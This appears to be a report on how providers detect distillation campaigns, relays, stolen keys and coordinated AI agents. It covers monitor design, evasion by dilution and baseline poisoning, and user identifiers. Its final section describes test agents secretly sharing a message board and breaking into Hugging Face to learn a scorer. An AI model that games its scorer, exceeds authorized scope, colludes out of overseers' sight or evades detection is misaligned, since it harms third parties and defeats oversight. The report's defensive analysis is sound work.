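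Khilar calls the fourth step hollowing. It counters one kind of dilution, in which an actor mixes ordinary text into every account. This makes each account's deviation smaller, but the deviations still point the same way. A matrix that keeps the sizes of the deviations gives more weight to a harmless user who asks only about chemistry than to 50 accounts that each spend half their queries on maths. The hollowed matrix leaves out the sizes, so the 50 accounts can still stand out.

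### Harmless groups set the bar

Unrelated or legitimate accounts also behave in similar or synchronized ways. Many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Because of this benign coordination, the monitor finds some coherent group every week, and it can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group.

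Let B be the score that the highest-scoring harmless group exceeds in only a share α of weeks. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of α catches a campaign with score ψ exactly when ψ > B. Khilar concedes that this nearly restates the definition of a threshold. It is useful in practice because B depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

Some campaigns can't be reliably detected by any test of this kind. Suppose that in half of all harmless weeks, a harmless group sends queries that have the same probability distribution as the campaign's, and that the rest of the traffic is unrelated to these queries. A week with the campaign is then statistically identical to a week with that group. If the monitor raises false alarms in at most 1% of harmless weeks, it can do so in at most 2% of the weeks with the group, so it can catch the campaign at most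 2% of the time. In general, if the group appears in a harmless week with probability π and the false alarm rate is at most α, the detection rate can't exceed α/π. A better model or more computing power doesn't help, because the queries contain nothing that separates the two cases. Relays, which forward real customers' requests, may come close to this situation, although Khilar did not simulate one.

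If the campaign differs even slightly from harmless traffic, the provider can detect it by accumulating evidence over several weeks. The best possible sequential test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks,

where D is the relative entropy, the average evidence that one week's score adds in favour of a campaign. With α at 1%, the numerator is about 4.6. A campaign with D = 1 would last about five weeks before detection, and one with D = 0.1 about 46 weeks. Imitating ordinary users thus buys the attacker time rather than permanent safety, but 46 weeks may be more than enough to train a model. The formula also assumes that the campaign continues and that the weekly scores are independent.

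Khilar also works out that the campaign hardest to detect consists of real users' prompts, with the useful topic appearing more often than usual. If a share p of ordinary queries is useful, an attacker who sends n queries can add only about √(2p(1−p) × n × ln(1/α)) useful ones before an ideal monitor would notice. In WildChat, where p was 1.48% for maths, the attacker could add about 51 useful queries over twelve weeks to the roughly 290 expected in the same number of ordinary queries. Sending four times as many queries would only double the number added.

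This limit is strict because it assumes that the monitor is told which accounts to watch. In the version of this campaign that Khilar tested, half the prompts were about maths. By the same theory, an ideal monitor given the accounts would need only three or four queries to detect the campaign. Khilar's monitor had to find the accounts first, and it almost never detected the campaign. The calculation overstates this contrast because it treats ordinary users as interchangeable, when some of them ask mostly about maths. Even so, most of the difficulty is probably in finding the group.

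### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar ran three versions of the monitor that use the same score but choose groups differently on the later weeks. The plain version skips hollowing, the hollowed version follows the five steps, and the multi-group version scores up to 20 groups from the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest score.

| Planted group | Plain | Hollowed | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
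| Campaign using a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same dataset, half mixed with ordinary text | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless maths benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless maths benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| No planted group (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The hollowed version's 57% for mixed campaigns is the highest of three runs, the lowest of which was 50%. The result was 89% with a different embedding model and 96% in whole weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts, so the method does seem able to detect campaigns mixed with ordinary text, though how well is uncertain. The false-alarm rate is less certain than the table suggests, because windows from the same week contain the same traffic. Khilar notes that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about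 12%.

The 100% figure applies to one narrow dataset. On the development weeks, the plain version caught 93% of campaigns built from the same maths questions and 62% of those built from programming tasks, but only 1% of those built from a broad collection of instructions. An actor who wants general ability rather than maths might therefore be much harder to find.

Tests that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns on the development weeks. Real providers may do better with classifiers trained on known campaigns. In a follow-up paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its classifiers have banned tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the claim is accurate, many real distillation accounts are easier to recognize individually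 than Khilar's planted ones.

The most serious practical problem, shown in the benchmark rows, is that the hollowed version raises an alarm every time a legitimate customer uses ten accounts to test a model on a set of school maths problems. Khilar had designed the score to detect machine-generated questions, but on the development weeks it caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often (94%) than generated ones (79%). It responds to any group that concentrates on a topic ordinary users rarely ask about. A benchmark covering many subjects set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks. A provider with many customers who evaluate models would need another way to distinguish their test runs from distillation.

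### What an attacker loses by blending in

A missed campaign does less damage if the attacker learns little from it. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 questions and answers from each type of campaign. Before training, the model could solve 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. The plain dataset raised this by 10.4 percentage points, the half-and-half mixture by 7.6, and the least detectable campaign by 2.2. In another variant, a language model rewrote maths problems in the style of real users. This campaign also evaded every detector and raised the score by 4.4 points, which is 42% of the gain from the plain dataset and at least as much as any other undetected campaign.

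The cost probably comes from a shortage of questions that are both useful and convincing. A classifier labeled only 7.9% of the rewritten problems as user-like, although a stronger model might write better ones. A relay wouldn't have this shortage, because its customers supply the questions.

Mixing in ordinary text did not reduce the gain for a different small model that already had the skill. It gained about 10 points from 100 maths questions either way, probably because it needed to learn only the answer format. The comparison is also small, since the 4.4-point gain amounts to about 18 of 400 problems, and the answers came from datasets rather than from the model under attack.

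### Why past weeks are an unreliable guide

The monitor's alarm threshold has to reflect how distinctive harmless groups normally are. Khilar sets it from whole past weeks, comparing each one with the four weeks before it, just as the monitor does with a new week. Randomly shuffling past queries or accounts and scoring the result would destroy benign coordination, so the threshold would be too low and the monitor would raise too many false alarms.

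Thresholds go out of date even when they are set on real traffic. Those that Khilar set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Benign coordination also changed. The strongest common pattern in real traffic was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled traffic during the development weeks, and 2.22 times as strong during the later ones. A provider would need to keep measuring benign coordination on its own traffic.

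Updating the baseline creates another weakness, because a campaign that grows slowly becomes part of the baseline. When a campaign built up over the eight calibration weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the hollowed version, from 80% to 2% for the plain version, and from 89% to zero for the multi-group version. A long history gives little protection, because the threshold is the level that only 1% of past scores exceed. Once more than 1% of the history contains the campaign, its own scores determine the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old baselines beside the current ones. In one test on the development weeks, a frozen baseline raised detection of a slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

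A competing method has a similar weakness. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a whole window of traffic without dividing it into accounts. They turn 1,500 queries into embeddings and compare them with samples of past harmless queries using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

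If the window and the sample come from the same mix of topics, the result is close to zero. The threshold comes from comparing harmless samples with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

With a clean reference, the test flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an extraction attack, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. Larger windows helped a great deal, as the earlier statistical model predicts for a constant harmful share. In a separate comparison at the 5% share, detection rose from 1.2% with 100 queries to 74.4% with 1,500. Liu and colleagues then added attack queries to the supposedly harmless reference:

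| Attack queries in the reference | Harmless windows flagged | Caught, 5% attack traffic | Caught, 10% attack traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0% |

When the reference and the window contain the same share of attack traffic, the test almost never detects the attack, and harmless windows start to look abnormal instead.

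Khilar ran a version of Liu and colleagues' test on the development weeks. It caught 60% of the maths campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of harmless weeks, against a target of 1%. Khilar then adjusted the thresholds to give both methods a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the test caught 58% of the campaigns, while the plain version of Khilar's own method caught 80%. The results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' partly because real traffic drifts from month to month, whereas their harmless windows and reference came from the same datasets. However, Khilar developed the rival method and used smaller reference samples in the comparison. The two tests also have different purposes. Liu and colleagues' test flags a stretch of traffic that looks wrong but does not identify any accounts.

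### Rare accounts in a large population

In Khilar's weekly tests, the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts watched. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. To get closer to that share, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and added more and more harmless ones, collected from different weeks of the year. Khilar set the thresholds in this test using the harmless test data themselves, which no provider could do in practice. The table gives detection rates for campaigns without ordinary text mixed in.

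| Accounts watched | Planted share | Plain | Hollowed | Multi-group | True group scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, Khilar gave the scoring step the 50 planted accounts directly, and their score passed the threshold for the plain version every time. The data still contained evidence of the campaign, but the plain and hollowed versions selected the wrong accounts because harmless groups formed stronger patterns in the matrix, so the campaign's pattern ranked second or lower. The multi-group version does better because it uses more than the strongest pattern.

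That improvement mostly disappears with realistic thresholds. In populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, the best usable version of the multi-group method had a 5% false-alarm rate and caught 53% to 100% of the plain dataset campaigns, but only 3% to 10% of those mixed with ordinary text. At planted shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept to the intended false-alarm rate and caught campaigns reliably. Real populations of this size might be harder, because the test populations combined accounts from different weeks, which breaks up harmless groups that were active at the same time.

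Dividing a large population into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. When each group contained only one planted account, every detector failed in all 352 tests. The monitor has to examine the accounts together, which may not be possible if an actor spreads them across several companies, as Anthropic says proxy networks do.

### Starting from accounts already known

The method is more promising when other evidence has already identified part of a campaign. Khilar assumed the provider knew 15 of the 50 planted accounts, and added the 50 accounts whose deviations matched theirs most closely. The enlarged group contained 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Searching for matches to known accounts avoids having to compare every possible group, which is where the blind search failed.

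The conditions were favourable, though, because the thresholds again came from the test data and Khilar knew how many accounts to look for. Adding 50 accounts to the known 15 gives a group of 65, so at least 15 must be innocent, and an automatic ban on the group would also ban those innocent accounts.

A query alarm could itself supply some of the known accounts. When the plain version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An actor can influence which accounts get flagged by concentrating its most conspicuous queries on a few accounts. In that case the plain version flagged none of the campaign's other accounts, while the hollowed version still flagged about half of them.

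The follow-up paper uses request timing instead of text to extend a list of known accounts. It is by the same author, so it isn't an independent check of the first. When several workers share a pool of accounts, an account tends to be busy while the others are idle, and a request on one account often starts just after an answer on another has finished. Khilar planted simulated pools in three one-hour records of traffic from a public AI platform, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. The timing method started from a fifth of a pool's accounts and compared the rest with unrelated accounts. For four types of pool, it ranked the pool account higher in 94% to 100% of pairs within 20 minutes. It did much worse when the attacker deliberately disturbed the timing, and the figure for one type fell from at least 91% to 69%.

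Benign coordination can also look like a campaign in timing data. One of the four pools represented a legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys, and the method classified it as the same type as one of the simulated campaigns. The platform's real traffic also contained 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to one model. Assigning requests to accounts at random would typically have made the counts vary by about 14 either way, so one program was almost certainly dividing the work among them. Khilar could not tell who ran the program or whether it broke any rule.

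## What can be seen when many users share one account or key?

Many people can also use one account, which is the reverse of the Sybil problem. Linking accounts doesn't help here, because the provider may know which account sent a request but not who wrote it. Someone else usually knows more, and who that is depends on how people came to share the account.

| Situation | What the model provider sees | Who could see more |
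|---|---|---|
| A company's application serves its own customers | All requests under the company's name, perhaps with a code for each user | The company, which has its users' logins, payments and network addresses |
| A cloud or routing service resells access | The reseller's requests, with whatever customer details it passes on | The reseller, and any application company that buys from it |
| A relay forwards requests through fraudulent accounts | Accounts in false names, each with pieces of several people's work | The relay's operator, who is unlikely to help |
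| A thief uses a stolen key beside its owner | Two people's requests under one genuine customer's name | The owner, who can find out which requests its own software sent |

In the first two situations, a legitimate company stands between the provider and the users and can tell the provider which requests belong together.

### Codes for individual users

An intermediary platform serves its own users through its account with a model provider. With each request, it can send an end-user identifier, a code that stays the same for each user. The provider can then combine evidence from one user's requests without learning the user's name.

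OpenAI's version is the safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing each username or email address into a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input. According to *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, the identifier replaces an older "user" field and lets OpenAI give platforms more useful feedback about violations.

Anthropic accepts a similar code in a request's metadata. It is also testing user profiles, which its *Create User Profile* documents. A platform registers each end customer once and then sends the profile's code with that customer's requests.

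Routing services, which offer many companies' models through one connection, have their own rules. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* and OpenRouter's documentation provide two examples.

| Service | What the platform sends | Required? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A hashed username or email address, or a session ID for visitors without a login | No, but recommended | OpenAI can delay answers to one user or block that user |
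| Anthropic, metadata | A code without names, email addresses or phone numbers | No | Anthropic "may use" it to help detect abuse |
| Anthropic, user profiles (beta) | A profile code, with optional details such as country and sign-up date | No | Anthropic can attribute the request to that customer |
| Vercel | A code of up to 64 characters | No requirement stated | Vercel forwards it, so the provider can act against one user |
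| OpenRouter | A stable code, which OpenRouter hashes before passing it on | No | Without it, one user's block can affect the whole account |

A platform that leaves the code out can lose its own access to a model. According to OpenAI's guidance on safety checks, the company returns errors and sends a warning email when an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model. If the requests include user identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and in a high-confidence case it blocks the identifier. These measures currently concern risky biology and chemistry. OpenAI adds that it can't yet unblock an individual identifier, and that the whole organization may still lose access after repeated violations.

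In Anthropic's user profiles, an "application" profile stands for one person who uses the platform's product, while a "passthrough" profile stands for a company that buys access from the platform. Such a company may have thousands of users of its own, so a monitor that treated it as one user would bring the dilution back. The example in the documentation also contains an active "trust grant" for cyber work, which suggests that Anthropic may permit sensitive work for one end customer without permitting it for the whole platform.

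Vercel says its code accompanies requests for OpenAI's models served by Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, and for Anthropic's models served by Bedrock or Google's Vertex. But the cloud company receives those requests, and Vercel doesn't say whether the cloud company shares the code with the model's developer.

### Why the platform has to be honest

If a platform assigns user codes honestly, grouping actions by code undoes most of the dilution. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 60 harmful actions among an organization's 10,000 had an expected score of 0.60. If the organization is an application and one user took all 60 of those actions and no others, a monitor that groups by user code gives that user a score of 7.75.

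Even when a platform assigns codes honestly, each code identifies an account on the platform, not a person. Someone who registers 20 times gets 20 codes, and if they take three harmful actions under each, the score falls to 1.73. OpenAI therefore asks platforms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which may be difficult for a service that offers free trials to anyone with an email address. A visitor without a login may get a new code on every visit. One person who uses two applications will also have two codes if the applications number or hash their users differently.

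A dishonest platform can change a user's code or put many users under one code, and the provider has no independent record to check the codes against. Anthropic's profile details have the same weakness, because Anthropic records them "as the platform states them". False codes can be worse than none, because a monitor that groups actions by code may split one user's actions into dozens of harmless-looking groups, while a monitor that ignored the codes would at least have kept those actions in one account.

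Some false codes will look odd, because real users come back, differ a lot in how much they send and mostly keep to one or two languages. A provider could look for platforms whose users do none of this. That would show that the codes are wrong, but not which requests came from the same user.

Anthropic describes a platform whose operator knew its users well but worked against Anthropic. The platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access, disguised where their requests came from, and used a service with zero data retention, which keeps no record of the content. Its developers also built software that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Some worrying requests still reached Anthropic, which began investigating when its classifier blocked one. But even perfect user codes would have shown the company only part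 of each researcher's work, because the platform sent other sensitive requests elsewhere. The company banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partner companies.

A legitimate company's account can also carry strangers' requests without the company knowing. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) notes that people route their own requests through customer-support chatbots that lack strict limits. These requests would look to the provider like the company's support traffic, and the company might notice only a larger bill.

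### Inside a relay

Lenhard, who used to work on a gateway for AI models, describes a supply chain much like the one Dekker found. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one connection, and relays sell access to the pool. Nearly all the relays Lenhard examined run one of two open-source gateway programs, which many companies also use legitimately.

For every request, the gateway program picks a key from the pool, forwards the request, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. One customer's requests can therefore end up on many accounts, and each account also carries other customers' requests, so the provider faces fragmentation and dilution together. The relay's own software keeps the user list and logs that would solve both problems.

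Poison Claude, the discount service whose prices appeared earlier, works in much the same way. Okta found that the service gives each customer a Poison Claude key, then routes every request to one of its pooled accounts, out of the customer's sight. A configuration error revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. The operator can read all their prompts because it forwards them to a model.

A second service in Okta's research, Ecomagent, may put one more company between the user and the developer. A sample answer in its documentation contained a code typical of Google's cloud platform, so a request for Claude would have passed through Ecomagent and then Google before reaching the model. Okta found no such code when it tested the service, and the route may have changed by then.

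The relay account in Anthropic's September 2026 report served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One of them took a sensitive piece of work from first idea to final draft in about an hour. If the account was active for four days, that hour was about 1% of the time. It would hardly have affected a score for the whole account, and a daily review would have come too late to stop the work.

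A monitor reading single sessions would have seen most or all of the work, but Anthropic says its classifiers didn't block the work, which also had legitimate uses. The suspicious evidence was that somebody had created the account from a random email address shortly before using it, and that the operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The session showed what the customer wanted and the account showed that the access was fraudulent, but neither identified the customer.

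Anthropic says its systems can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. This could stop a relay from using that account, but it would not reveal the relay's customers, because the person who shows an ID is the operator or someone the operator has paid.

### Moonshot's customers

Moonshot's alleged forwarding is harder to deal with because the intermediary was a large AI developer with its own customers. Those customers had chosen Kimi and had no reason to disguise themselves. By Anthropic's count, almost 300,000 requests arrived in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about six per account per day. Most requests went to Claude's Opus models, and most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

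Anthropic could still infer something about individual customers from what they wrote. It says that one, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera records to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another was an engineer at a large state-owned company whose requests contained working passwords. These people were probably among the easiest to recognize, and many other requests may have contained nothing so distinctive.

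The two kinds of misuse in this case need different units of aggregation. The bulk harvesting involved all 5,380 accounts, while the surveillance involved one Kimi customer whose requests could have gone through any of them. Moonshot was able to see that customer's whole history, but Anthropic had only what Moonshot forwarded.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about DeepSeek, which it says tagged customers who used certain coding tools and relayed requests from selected ones to Claude. A provider receiving these requests would see many programmers doing ordinary programming, as it would in many legitimate accounts.

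These are one company's allegations. Anthropic gives the number of requests and accounts but doesn't publish the evidence that ties them to Moonshot. Moonshot didn't respond when CNBC asked about the accusations.

### Stolen keys

A thief who uses a stolen key acts through a real customer's account, so whether the theft stands out depends largely on that account's history.

In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR, which evaluates AI models, through a researcher's badly secured web application (METR, 2026). The thief used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice sooner because its own experiments use enormous amounts of text and produce many strange errors. It also had no bill to watch and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

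The same kind of theft was obvious at a small software company in Mexico. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), the company normally spent about $180 a month on AI, and the theft produced a bill of about $82,000 in two days. That is roughly $41,000 a day, similar to the $29,000 a day in METR's case, but heavy, irregular use was normal on METR's account.

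METR recognized the theft when it found that the extra usage was not part of any evaluation. The developer could have seen the increase but had no list of METR's experiments. In principle, a key's owner could compare the provider's record of requests with its own and treat any request missing from its own as theft. The owner would have to log everything its software sends, and perhaps what its suppliers send too. In one of Anthropic's cases, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an organization's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.

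Stolen keys are easy to find. A second study by Okta examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and that a seller gave away on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained 24 working API keys for AI services and 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic accounts. Websites use login tokens to recognize browsers that have already signed in, so a thief who copies one looks like the owner. Okta recommends spending caps and rules that accept a key only from known network addresses.

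Some thieves now collect keys automatically. Moses, on Amazon's security blog, describes campaigns that Amazon observed between 3 October and 5 November 2026, in which attackers ran AI agents on Artex, an open-source framework for testing network security. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents in the main campaign looked for exposed AI applications and gateways, took their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a pool. The model requests behind the next searches were then charged to the pooled keys.

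The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that the attackers may not have breached all of them. Amazon attributes the activity "with moderate confidence" to several groups linked to China, citing the language of the prompts, time-zone settings, choice of targets and tools.

A campaign like this is hard to see from any one account. Each owner can notice only the extra use of its own key, and a model provider sees small parts of the campaign under the names of many genuine customers. Amazon saw more because the agents sent requests containing their working memory to its decoy servers, which posed as popular services for reaching AI models. A provider could also use that memory to link requests that billing records don't connect, if the same notes and target lists appear under keys with different owners.

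A key owner's bill may become a weaker sign that the key has been stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. Buyers enter several stolen keys and set a budget cap, which could keep each owner's charges low enough to go unnoticed.

A stolen key can also serve many people at once. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* covers a 2024 experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to Amazon's model service. About 40 days later, the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days, nearly all of them sexual role-play with various characters. Permiso concluded that somebody was probably running a chatbot service on the key. Permiso could read the prompts because it had switched on logging, without which an account owner would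 probably have seen little more than the bill.

A decoy credential has no legitimate users, so there is no normal traffic to hide its misuse. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes placing fake cloud credentials on a small network of decoy servers. Any attempt to use one sets off an alert, and the servers record the network address of whoever took it. Decoys don't directly reveal misuse of real keys, but a provider could search its real accounts for the same addresses.

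### Dividing an account's traffic into users

If nobody supplies reliable codes, a provider can try to divide the traffic itself. Recognizing that many people share an account is easier than telling them apart. An account used around the clock for unrelated projects in six languages probably has several users, which may be enough reason to investigate it as a relay. To determine what one of those users did, the provider has to know which sessions came from the same user.

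Requests from the same session are the easiest to link. Many model interfaces keep no memory between calls, so the user's program sends the whole conversation with each new message. If one request repeats an earlier one and adds a turn, the two almost certainly belong to the same session, even if a relay sent them through different accounts. The match has to include the user's own words, because all of an application's conversations may start with the same hidden instructions.

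Joining different sessions of one user takes weaker clues such as language, time of day and task. The method for linking accounts works here too, and the starting odds are much better. Suppose an account has 400 sessions from 20 customers, with 20 sessions each. Two sessions picked at random have odds of 1 to 20 of sharing a user, compared with 1 to 100,000 for the two random accounts in the earlier example. The following percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the clues are independent:

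| What two sessions share | Pairs with the same user | Pairs with different users | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Time of day | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Project, such as the same program or document | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |

Two sessions that share a language and a time of day have about a 28% chance of belonging to the same user, or about 97% if they also share a project.

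False links are a risk here too. Linking sessions by language and time alone would connect each session to about 28 sessions from other people and put nearly all 400 in one group. Requiring all three matches reduces this to about one false link for every seven sessions, while each session keeps about four correct links.

The stricter rule relies heavily on the project, which is a poor clue for the users who matter most. Someone who splits a harmful task into pieces that seem unrelated will look like several users with different projects. Colleagues working on one document may also look like a single user. Time of day can mislead too, because agents work through the night. Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and replayed them to Claude later. If so, the timing would reflect Xiaomi's schedule instead of the customers'.

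There is little public evidence about how well such a division works. Anthropic's count of more than a dozen customers on one relay account suggests that its investigators could separate them at least roughly, but the company doesn't explain how it did so or how sure it is of the number. The Cloudflare classifier correctly identified 98% of shared and unshared network addresses, but it only detected that many people were present, which is easier than telling them apart.

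A provider could measure this on honest platforms among its customers by hiding their user codes, dividing the traffic by language, time and task, and comparing the resulting groups with the codes. Relay traffic would probably be harder to divide than traffic from these platforms, because relays' gateway programs spread each customer's traffic over many accounts. The provider would have to pool those accounts before dividing the traffic. If the pool held 50 times as many customers, the starting odds in the example would fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,000.

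## Which unit fits agents that act together?

In the cases so far, people directed the misuse, and the provider had to work out which accounts were theirs. AI agents can also coordinate with one another when nobody has told them to. The customer account then says little about who acted with whom. One account may run thousands of agents that have no contact, while agents from different accounts can work together through any service that they can all write to. An overseer has four other units to choose from:

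| Unit | What it contains | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | One running copy of a model, in its own context | An agent that breaks the rules alone | Shows only one part of shared work |
| Task tree | A lead agent, the agents it started, and any that those started | A job that a lead agent splits up | Leaves out agents from other jobs |
| Channel group | All instances that use one shared channel or workspace | Agents that exchange information, whoever started them | Includes bystanders, and the channel may be unknown |
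| Model version | All instances that run on the same weights | A bad habit learned in training | Includes agents that have no contact |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one chat session with one user. It treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. That exception is a good reason to consider the channel group as a unit, because a shared folder or database can connect agents that have no other link.

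### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August, describe the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research produced the METR report after six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information.

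In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a practice program through one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks probably had no solution, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

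About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

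Few of OpenAI's monitors covered what these agents were doing. Its program for monitoring models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. The alerts in its report came from tools that watch networks, computer accounts and services. On 27 June, one of these tools flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led staff to rebuild the package service, which agents had taken over.

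OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. An internal team had seen an agent use an earlier board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report mentions no monitor in place before the incident that combined evidence from several runs, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked. But some staff knew that the agents shared a channel, so they could have treated those agents as a group.

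### What each unit would have shown

Much of the attack was visible in single transcripts. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the practice server, not Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made both assessments, so they may be optimistic. Even so, noticing that something was wrong probably didn't require grouping the agents.

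Single transcripts were much less useful for working out the size of the operation and who contributed what. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and the next day it developed a way to read files on the company's servers. Another ran the first commands there. Hundreds of others reused these results. Responders who stopped only the agent behind an alert would have left the rest running and still able to use everything that agent had posted.

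Task trees would not have helped much either. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for starting a small number of subagents, but the agents on the board came from separate runs. Only the launch record for the whole test would have covered them all. If the test included 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 1,200 on the board made up 6%.

The agents did form a hierarchy of their own. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator, so a tree rebuilt from its assignments would have missed most of the agents. METR also used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack when joining was at its peak. An assignment or a division of labour was among the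 reasons for only 25 of them, although METR did not check the classifications carefully.

The channel group fits this incident best because it includes agents from separate runs and from both models. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and at least one of the agents METR reviewed recognized it as malicious and decided to stay out. The channel's boundaries were also unclear. Agents had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services.

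A channel can connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. A monitor that grouped only simultaneous runs, or only instances of one model version, would have missed this connection.

Grouping by model version would have separated agents that were working together on the message board. It would also have combined the few GPT-5.6 Sol agents there with everything customers were doing with that model. The version is a better unit for finding out whether training caused the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly level, while more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.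 A monitor that followed only one agent run or one message board could not have detected this trend.

Even then, the weights are only part of the explanation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of the company's coding product. An overseer who compares versions should therefore also record each instance's setup.

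Adding up suspicion scores over a whole version is also risky because a slight change in phrasing may make all of a new version's harmless actions score a little higher. These small differences add up, as they do for a large customer with an unusual average score.

### Records that identify and connect agents

To group agents in any of these ways, an overseer needs to know which instance performed each action. Chan and colleagues point out that user accounts aren't enough, because they separate the activities of different users but not the instances working for one user. They propose giving each instance an ID, made up of a unique string and attached information, such as which instance created it and which others it has created. They give the example of an influence campaign in which one instance starts many more, each aimed at a different person. An investigator who caught one of these could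 follow the links back to the instance that started them.

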